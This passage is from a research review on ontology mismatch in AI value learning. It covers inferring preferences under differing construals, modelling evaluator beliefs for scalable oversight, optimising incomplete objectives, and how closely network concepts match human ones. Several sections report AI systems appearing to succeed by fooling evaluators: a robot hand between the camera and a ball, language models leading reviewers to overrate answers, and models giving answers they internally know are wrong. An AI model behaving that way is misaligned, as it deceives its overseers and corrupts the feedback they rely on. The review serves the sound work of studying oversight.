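Rane and colleagues also give a bound on the cost of ignoring construals. If one policy comes from the standard method and another from the joint method, their values on the true task differ by at most

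γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The last term is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single action, and lies between 0 and 2. The bound is uninformative about large misunderstandings, although Rane and colleagues call it tight. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, every policy is worth between −10 and 10, so no two can differ in value by more than 20. If someone mistakes an open door for a wall, the last term is 2 and the bound is 180. An upper bound also can't show that a misunderstanding causes a large loss of value, so the case for modelling construals rests mainly on examples.

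### The bakery and the mazes

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise she can walk through the building, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows she can walk through it infers that she prefers the fast food restaurant.

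Rane and colleagues illustrated this with a set of mazes that have a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue blocks are obstacles, but some contain light blue squares, called "notches", that people can walk through. A simulated person who prefers pink but ignores the notches can reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, so she goes to pink once and yellow twice.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how the joint method interprets this. Suppose a person goes to her preferred goal 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and the observer initially considers all four combinations of preference and construal equally likely. The probabilities of seeing one pink and two yellow visits, in the right mazes, are:

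| | Notices the notches | Ignores the notches |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the middle column and assigns a probability of 0.1 to a preference for pink. The joint method uses both columns and assigns it a probability of about 0.83. In the actual simulations, the standard method also assigned a high probability to a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The two methods did about equally well when the person understood the notches.

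The maze with an open route to the pink goal is essential. Without it, a person who ignores the notches would go to yellow whichever goal she preferred. With the same made-up numbers, the joint method would then give pink a probability of about 0.36, which is better than the standard method's 0.01, but the observer would still lean towards the wrong answer.

Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people. For each simulated person, the participants said whether she realised that she could walk through notches and whether she preferred the pink goal. When she preferred pink but ignored the notches, 70% correctly inferred her preference. In the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% did. The participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. These correlations are based on only four scenarios, and the standard method gets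 the 70% case wrong, so the 70% is better evidence. However, the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal after a strong hint, but not how often they do so unprompted.

The joint method is a clear improvement, but it deals with a mild kind of ontology mismatch. The observer has a short list of possible construals, all built from its own variables, and "pink goal" means the same thing to everyone. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list wouldn't be enough in real settings. To understand the child with the juice, the observer would need a construal in which the height of the juice determines how much there is.

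In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to driving. They take the driver's goals as given and infer what she tends to overlook. In a simple driving game with 1,000 simulated drivers, they estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries ten times the penalty of hitting a cone, so drivers attend to parked cars despite the bias, which therefore rarely affects what they do. This suggests that ordinary behaviour may reveal little about some of the most dangerous blind spots. The study also used real traffic scenes, but with simulated drivers.

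### What the evaluator believes she saw

Ratings raise a similar problem. In a 2017 experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes they gave the hand a good rating when it was only between the camera and the ball, because it appeared to be grasping the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose interpreting such a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. If designers know that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can conclude that she values grasping.

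Their theory starts with a trajectory ξ, the complete sequence of states and actions. The evaluator's ontology is a map λ that assigns a number to each feature ω she cares about, indicating how strongly the feature is present in ξ. She attaches a value R(ω) to each feature, and the value of the trajectory is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω), summed over all features ω.

The evaluator may not see the whole trajectory. Even if she does, she may be unable to judge some features, such as whether a long proof is correct. A separate map ε therefore describes how strongly she believes each feature to be present when she sees an observation o. Her score is

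S(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω), summed over all features ω.

Because R is the same in both formulas, designers who know λ and ε can look for values that explain her scores and then use them to evaluate what actually happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* represented the evaluator's beliefs as probabilities over complete sequences of states. Lang and Forré think it is more realistic to assume that people form beliefs about a few features.

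Suppose the evaluator of the robot hand cares about two features, whether it grasps the ball (worth 10) and whether it scratches the table (worth −4). The designers don't know these values. She watches three videos:

| Video | What happened (grasp, scratch) | What she believes (grasp, scratch) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 |

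In videos 2 and 3, the hand only seems to grasp the ball. It hides the scratch in video 2, but the scratch is visible in video 3.

If the designers have only the first two videos and assume that she saw what happened, they infer that a grasp and a scratch are each worth 10. The robot would then try to do both. If they use her beliefs instead, they correctly infer that a grasp is worth 10, but they learn nothing about scratches, because any value c for a scratch fits the scores, however many similar videos she rates.

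Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. To find it, take every set of values r that would give each observation a score of zero:

Σ ε(o, ω) · r(ω) = 0 for every observation o.

Adding r to the true values never changes a score, but it may change the value of a trajectory. The ambiguity is the set of all changes that can result. With the first two videos, r can be (0, c) for any c, so the ambiguity consists of every multiple of the amount of scratching.

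The ambiguity vanishes if no such r affects the value of any possible trajectory, in which case Lang and Forré call the model of the evaluator complete. This is the case whenever the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw in various observations. Adding the third video satisfies this condition. The true features of video 2, (0, 1), equal the features she believes she saw in video 3 minus those she believes she saw in video 2, or (1, 1) − (1, 0), so the true value of video 2 must be 6 − 10 = −4.

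The designers could have worked this out from videos 2 and 3 alone, even though she was wrong about both. Her beliefs don't have to be true, as long as they vary enough and the designers know what they are. The second requirement is demanding. If the designers mistakenly think that she noticed the failed grasp in video 3, they will attribute the whole score of 6 to the scratch and teach the robot to scratch tables.

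A harmful feature that the evaluator never notices remains a problem. Lang and Forré describe a programmer who rates pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability. Her scores are consistent with her assigning any value to vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding one piece of code in which she spots a vulnerability can remove the ambiguity. Prior knowledge can also help. If designers know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, they can infer the values of four features from three rated stories.

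The theory mostly assumes that the evaluator can give exact scores, but people usually compare two options, which reveals only the difference between their scores. In the robot example, comparisons would show that a scratch lowers the score by 4 but not how much a grasp raises it, because the evaluator believes that the hand grasped the ball in all three videos. To show that, she would also have to compare a video in which she thinks the hand missed.

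A deeper limitation is that λ has to give the correct strength of every feature in every possible trajectory. For the patient who wants to be well, each of the four possible translations of "ill" gives a different λ, and ratings of past patients can't determine which is right. Lang and Forré's ambiguity is therefore the uncertainty about her values that remains after someone has settled what her concepts mean.

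### Covering and linear ontology translation

Nobody can list all the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré also consider designers who use a different set from the evaluator's. The designers' model covers the evaluator's true model if, for any values she might assign to her features, the designers can assign values to theirs that give every trajectory the same value and every observation the same score as her model does. If a covering model is also complete, any feature values in it that reproduce her scores give the correct value for every trajectory.

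The drawback is that a covering model may have more ambiguity than the true one. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell which row either of them is in. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected. The designers' model distinguishes all 16 arrangements. It could therefore assign 1 to pressing when the hand is in the wrong row and −1 to the mirror image of that mistake, and the two would cancel out in every score. The ambiguity disappears if the designers require equal values for arrangements that differ only by a rotation or reflection.

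A linear ontology translation guarantees that one model covers another. It is a matrix Ψ that expresses each of the evaluator's features as a weighted sum of the designers' features. It has to work for what happened and also for what she believes:

λ = Ψλ̂ and ε = Ψε̂,

where λ̂ and ε̂ are the designers' versions of the two maps. For example, if the designers' model splits scratches into light and deep ones, the evaluator's "scratch" may simply be the sum of the two. The designers don't need to find Ψ, because they can fit values directly to their own features. It only has to exist.

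Requiring a translation to be linear rules out some meanings. Suppose an AI system represents the patient by two features, "virus" and "symptoms", which are each 0 or 1. If "ill" means having the virus, or if it means having symptoms, it equals one of these features, so the translation is linear. If it means having at least one of them, both weights must be 1, but then a patient with both gets a 2 instead of a 1. If it means having both, each weight must be 0, but then a patient with both gets a 0 instead of a 1. These last two translations become linear if the system has a third feature for having the virus and symptoms together.

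Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the designers' features. The designers would fit weights that predict the scores people give from the model's activity when it processes what the evaluator saw, then apply the same weights to its activity when it processes the complete trajectory.

For this to work, the model must be capable enough to recognise every feature that matters to people, including those they can't judge themselves, and its activity must represent these features linearly. Research with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more readable features, gives some reason to hope for this. The observations must also be varied enough that evaluators sometimes notice every kind of problem.

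The hardest requirement is that when the model processes an observation, its activity must contain the evaluator's mistakes. If she thinks the hand grasped the ball, the corresponding features must indicate a grasp. Lang and Forré consider this the most speculative part of their proposal and suggest three ways to achieve it:

- Designers could start with tasks where evaluators go wrong only because they lack information, and show the model exactly what they see.
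- They could prompt or train the model to think like a typical evaluator.
- They could use an earlier and less capable version of the model, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as people.

The first option seems the most promising. It closely resembles ordinary training on human feedback, except that during training the model never sees more than the evaluator did. Prompting looks less reliable because, as experiments by Mallen and colleagues suggest, a model may imitate an evaluator's wrong answers while still representing the truth internally. An earlier version of a model might make mistakes, but there is little reason to expect them to match a person's.

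### What optimisation does to omitted values

If the scores don't determine how bad a scratch is, the designers might leave scratches out of the robot's objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system optimises an objective that omits some of what people value.

In this model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is always better for the principal but uses up more of a limited resource. The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

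One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Only revenue and engagement are in the objective. Suppose the attributes can't fall below 0 and the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. If the system shifts resources steadily, the totals are:

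| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, so the problem is easy to miss. The objective keeps rising after the midpoint, but the designers end up worse off than when they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective that increases with each attribute it includes if and only if, for any level of utility, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, since extra revenue eventually stops compensating for lost well-being. The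 condition fails if gaining one unit of revenue always means losing one unit of well-being and the two are worth the same, because the exchange then leaves total utility unchanged.

The theorem is a good argument against optimising a fixed, incomplete objective without limit, but it assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If an omitted attribute improves along with the objective, optimisation needn't reduce it.

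One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything its objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. Another is to update the objective regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. For the recommendation service, revenue and engagement each add 1/2 per unit at the start, while diversity and well-being each add 1/14. At the midpoint, all four add 1/10, so the designers should stop there, where total utility is at its maximum of 20. Updating is guaranteed to help only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene.

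An ontology mismatch makes both remedies harder. A system without a variable for community well-being can't reliably hold it constant. Regular updates require the principal to notice what is getting worse and describe it in terms the system can represent.

### Evidence from human feedback

Nobody appears to have tested Lang and Forré's method on real human feedback. They leave experiments to future work and suggest starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs the researchers know. The underlying problem does occur with real people, though. Lang and Forré cite a study in which language models led evaluators with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

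The closest experiment with people concerns a different belief, which is how capable they think an AI system is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether this belief affects people's ratings. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people in each group.

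People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). However, neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. This is reasonable evidence that people with different beliefs can rate the same behaviour differently. But those beliefs were about the car's abilities, and the experiment didn't test whether people had misperceived a clip or lacked a concept they needed to judge it.

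Two other projects partly support the idea of fitting values to a model's internal features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found features whose activity correlates with human preferences, including one for privacy and respectful communication. *SparseRM* (2025) used a single small component that reads such features to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. On a test of truthfulness, four of its ten most important features concerned whether statements are correct. But neither project models the evaluator's beliefs separately from what an answer actually contains. If the evaluator rates an answer highly without noticing an error in it, this kind of training can make the error look valuable.

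## How far the concepts of trained networks match human ones

Lang and Forré suggested using a large model's internal activity as the designers' features, which works only if that activity represents the things people care about. A trained network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers called its representation. Researchers can partly test Lang and Forré's condition by checking which inputs have similar representations, then comparing the network's categories with those of another network or with people's judgements.

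### Do networks grow alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. If so, very different AI systems should end up with similar ontologies, and one might hope that people share them.

The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures on Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model represented the pictures and a language model represented the captions. For each item i, Huh and colleagues found its k = 10 nearest neighbours in each representation, N_a(i) and N_b(i), and measured the overlap:

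score = |N_a(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k, averaged over all items.

Huh and colleagues compared how vision models represent pictures with how language models represent the pictures' captions. If three of the ten pictures closest to a picture of a car in the vision model also have captions among the ten closest to its caption in the language model, that picture scores 0.3. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Scores were higher for better language models.

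Part of the apparent convergence was an artefact of size, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Measures that compare all items at once give even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the length of the list of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and recomputed the score s. This gave them a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

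(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 falls to about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. On one common global measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore agree more with vision models about which items are neighbours, but the study found no such agreement about the distances between them.

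You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and use them. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each representation, and counts the links that both sets contain. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally grew with ability. It weakened when they gave each shared link a weight of

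exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / c ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two representations, after rescaling, and c sets how strict the comparison is. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half when c is 1 and for practically nothing when c is 0.01. For translating a utility function, the result is mildly encouraging, since what belongs with what probably matters more than exact distances.

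A more damaging criticism is that the collection of pictures was too small. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing is closer. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently.

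Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so Koepke and colleagues also tried longer ones. Agreement between language and vision models rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. They repeated the original test with 55 language models. Among newer models, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer went with more agreement with vision models, though better scores on tests closer to word prediction still partly did. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a gap between vision and text models about three times as large as the gap between models of the same kind. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the kinds of agreement two networks reach depend on their training procedure and objective.

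Broad agreement is roughly what the theory of natural latents would predict, since a broad category leaves traces in many parts of a picture or a text. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that better measurements can't remove. If a pattern of activity always occurs together with two different things, correlations can't determine which one it represents. Two networks might group past patients identically even though one represents the virus and the other the symptoms.

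### Comparisons with human judgements

Networks could also resemble one another without resembling people. A common way to compare them with people is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected human answers at three levels. Some sets contained objects from broadly different categories, some contained three objects from the same category, and some tested where a category ends. Guessing would match the majority's answer a third of the time:

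| Type of question | Vision models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | 89% |

The models did worst on broad categories. One represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better. Koepke and colleagues had found that networks agreed with each other most on broad categories, so agreement between networks is a poor guide to agreement with people.

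Muttenthaler and colleagues largely repaired the mismatch. They fitted a "teacher" model to existing human judgements, used it to label many more sets of pictures, and trained the other models on those labels. Scores on broad categories rose to 66–69%. This is above the level of agreement among people, which is possible because the majority's answer is less noisy than any individual's. The retrained models were also usually better at learning a new class from a single example. However, people chose those classes, so we would expect a more human ontology to help.

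The categories used in training also affect how closely a network's concepts match human ones. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared models trained on 1,000 fine classes with models trained on a few broad ones. A model trained on eight classes matched human similarity judgements better than those trained on 1,000 for every type of object, from animals to tools.

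Language models have generally done well in such comparisons. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. Some of the judgements came from people and some from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For each group, they extracted 66 dimensions that explained its choices. Many of the models' dimensions had obvious meanings, such as "animal-related", and they corresponded closely to the human ones. People's judgements of pictures are structured similarly to their judgements of words, and according to *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, measures based on language models explained that shared structure best.

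The match is weaker for some types of concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings matched people's closely on features such as emotion, but less closely on sensory and motor features. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models matched people's ratings of individual sentences better than they matched the pattern of similarities among the sentences.

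All these comparisons average over many items, most of them ordinary, so a model can score well and still draw a concept's boundaries differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) looked for such differences by constructing pictures that models disagree about. It tested four vision models designed to withstand small malicious changes to pictures, using 1,008 artificial pictures for which two of the models confidently chose different classes. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture, and none of the four models agreed with them significantly more often than chance. Two models that disagree can't both be right, so the test doesn't measure how often the models misjudge ordinary pictures, but it is good evidence that none of them has especially human categories.

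A model may also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to its concepts. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), vision-language models were given a word and picked the colour that goes with it from a grid. They chose yellow for "banana" and pink for "pig", as people do, but chose the same blue square for "apple", "axolotl" and "toad". The blue square was therefore more likely a default answer than evidence that the models associate apples with blue.

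### Unusual category members and misapplied definitions

Asking a language model whether a car is a vehicle mostly tests whether it remembers its training data. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) therefore also asked questions that hardly anyone would write down, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took the objects and categories from a classic psychological study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis and asked people and AI systems about matching and mismatched pairs.

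Some systems put "words" in categories such as vehicles and clothing. They also classed several vegetables as fruit and objects from other categories as "weapons". The vegetable errors may be harmless, since botanists call a cucumber a fruit and a system could have picked up their usage. The errors about "words" are harder to justify. Rane and colleagues also show that such mismatches can lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks. For instance, a system applies a safety rule about weapons to whatever it classes as a weapon.

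A model may also define a concept correctly without having it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam designed for people is valid for an AI system only if the system misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people do. For example, a person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A system that misunderstands concepts in other ways may pass the exam without understanding them. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

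"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (Mancoridis et al., 2025) reports tests of seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even for concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 27% of examples (random guessing would misclassify 50%). They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

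This shows that a model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can apply the concept. It is less clear that the models' errors are unlike human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues give convincing examples, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it. Many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

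In another test, each model produced an example and later judged whether it was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so in under 2%, so such contradictions aren't inevitable. In a third, automated test, the models marked their own answers to new questions, and o3-mini did no better than average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every wrong mark as a misunderstanding of the concept. That seems too strict, because a model could understand the concept and still make an arithmetic mistake.

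### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might also predict the world well using different variables from the ones scientists use. Kepler could predict the orbits of planets very accurately by describing them as ellipses. Newton later explained the orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only on orbits would learn a model like Kepler's or one like Newton's.

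Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then tested what it had learned by checking how it generalised from a little new data. A network that already represents masses and distances should quickly learn to predict Newtonian forces. But when given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this network predicted the rest poorly.

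They next trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for the simple formula that best described its predictions. For one sample, the result was

F ∝ cos( cos( 2.19 m₁ ) ),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. The formula was different for each of five samples. A simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit, so the network might not have been able to infer the forces from the orbits alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force readings from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to work out how force changes with distance.

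They also tried a small version of the test on three leading language models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions of a planet in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, but no hint that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise that it applied here.

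Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a milder form of mismatch, although they almost always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but its boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The network tended to merge positions whose differences didn't matter for its original task of predicting legal moves. This could matter to a principal who cares which side is ahead, since that depends on the number of pieces. But the information wasn't lost. With further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves correctly identified the side with more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

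Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, explain much of the failure on orbits by the design of the network. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and checked how well a weighted sum of its internal activity predicted the variables in each theory:

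| Positions visible | Newton's forces (R²) | Kepler's ellipses (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction. Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, but with only two positions it had to compute the force.

The first network therefore had a good world model that humans also use, but a researcher who looked only for Newton's variables would have missed it. It also predicted more accurately over long periods than the Newtonian network, so training for prediction alone would have favoured Kepler's variables, even though Newton's are more useful for new problems. The test was easier than the original in one respect, because every planet orbited the same sun and the acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in Vafa's simulations.

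### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, may have found concepts that no person had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting such concepts from the network and finding chess positions that illustrate them. They showed these positions to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving them.

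So when people lack one of an AI system's concepts, they can sometimes learn it, as the patient could learn about silent infections. But four players is a small sample, and chess is a favourable case. The grandmasters and AlphaZero use the same board and rules, and both play to win. A new concept in chess is a pattern of familiar pieces, and anyone can check its value by playing. If an AI system had a new concept of a flourishing society, people would have no comparable way to check that it was a good one.

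### Sparse autoencoders

Methods for extracting concepts from a network may impose those concepts rather than find them. A popular method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first one's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of these features are easy to interpret, such as one for respectful communication found in a reward model. However, the researcher chooses the length of the list. If a network had a single complete set of basic concepts, autoencoders with lists of different lengths should all find it, as long as the lists were long enough.

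Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that sparse autoencoders do not break a network down into one canonical set of features. By combining autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that smaller ones leave out features that larger ones find. They also trained one autoencoder on the features of another, and found that features in a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a large autoencoder might have a single feature for a silent infection, while a small one has a feature for the virus and another for the absence of symptoms.

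The features may still be useful, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing how many to use based on the task. That is sensible for a researcher who knows which distinctions matter. But a designer who uses the features to represent a person's values would also be choosing part of the ontology when choosing their number. Too few features may merge things the person wants to keep apart.

### Causal abstraction and unrestricted maps

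A stricter test is whether the network uses a concept in the right way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this test. Suppose researchers think a medical network classifies a patient as ill or healthy and then selects a drug. They find the activity that seems to represent "ill" and replace it with the network's activity for a healthy patient. If their account is right, the network should now respond as if the patient were healthy. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows how the activity affects the network's output.

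The test still requires an alignment map, which connects patterns of activity to the variables in the researchers' account. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity, in which case passing the test would reveal nothing about the network.

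An unrestricted map is a problem because it lets researchers "find" many different concepts in the same network, much as Putnam could make "cat" refer to cherries. Suppose a network has a different pattern of activity for each combination of virus and symptoms. The researchers can label each of the four patterns either "ill" or "not ill", so they could find any of 16 concepts. One of these counts a patient as ill if she has the virus or the symptoms but not both.

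Restricting the map makes a match informative again. Most researchers require it to be linear, which for a yes-or-no concept means taking a weighted sum of the activity and applying a cut-off. In the small case, this rules out only two of the 16 concepts. But for 100 inputs represented in ten dimensions, it leaves only about 35 trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, fewer than one in a quadrillion. A linear map that separates the healthy from the ill among 100 patients represented this way is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

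However, a linear map misses any concept that the network represents nonlinearly. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers who allow nonlinear maps have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They can still guard against empty matches by testing the map on new inputs and by running the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, the match can't be due to anything the network learned. Gröger's study used shuffled captions as the same kind of control.

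Neither precaution determines what the patient meant by "ill". The four translations that fit the past data are all among the 14 concepts that a linear map allows. A network could contain all four, in which case the researchers would have to choose between them.

### Do models trained on human text already have human concepts?

Some people think the whole problem is small for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote. They argue that to predict what someone will write about friendship or illness, a model needs variables that track what people mean by those words. The commenter who thought language models had more or less solved the pointers problem made this kind of argument. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports it. Models trained only to predict text developed representations that predicted human judgements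 and resembled activity in the human brain. The odd-one-out studies also support this argument.

One reply is that a network can contain a concept without pursuing it. Mallen's experiments showed that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. A language model may well represent what the patient means by "ill", but it also represents what she will say to her doctor and what her doctor will write down. Training that rewards good outcomes for past patients could lead the system to pursue any of these. Having the right concept makes success possible and is an advantage over an agent like AIXI, but it doesn't ensure that training selects that concept as the goal.

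Another reply is that later training may change the concepts. Some extra training by Muttenthaler and colleagues moved lizards away from plants in their models' representations, and Liu and colleagues got a network to learn forces instead of ellipses by shortening its memory. Muttenthaler's training brought the models closer to people because the labels ultimately came from people. A system that learns mainly from whether it succeeds at a task has no such link to human judgments, and AlphaZero shows that such a system can acquire concepts people lack. This is a good reason to expect some drift, but not to expect human concepts to disappear, since a system that works with people still needs to understand them. None of these experiments followed a language model's concepts through long training on rewards, which would be the most direct way to settle this part of the dispute.

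The optimists are probably right that trained networks' everyday concepts match human ones in ordinary cases. How much that helps depends on how the system uses the concepts. Suppose its concept of "healthy" matches the patient's for 990 of 1,000 possible treatments. If it picks a treatment at random, there is a 1% chance that the concepts differ on it. If it picks the treatment that scores highest by its own concept, the chance could be far higher, because a treatment that only has to meet the system's concept of health may well score better than one that also has to meet the patient's.
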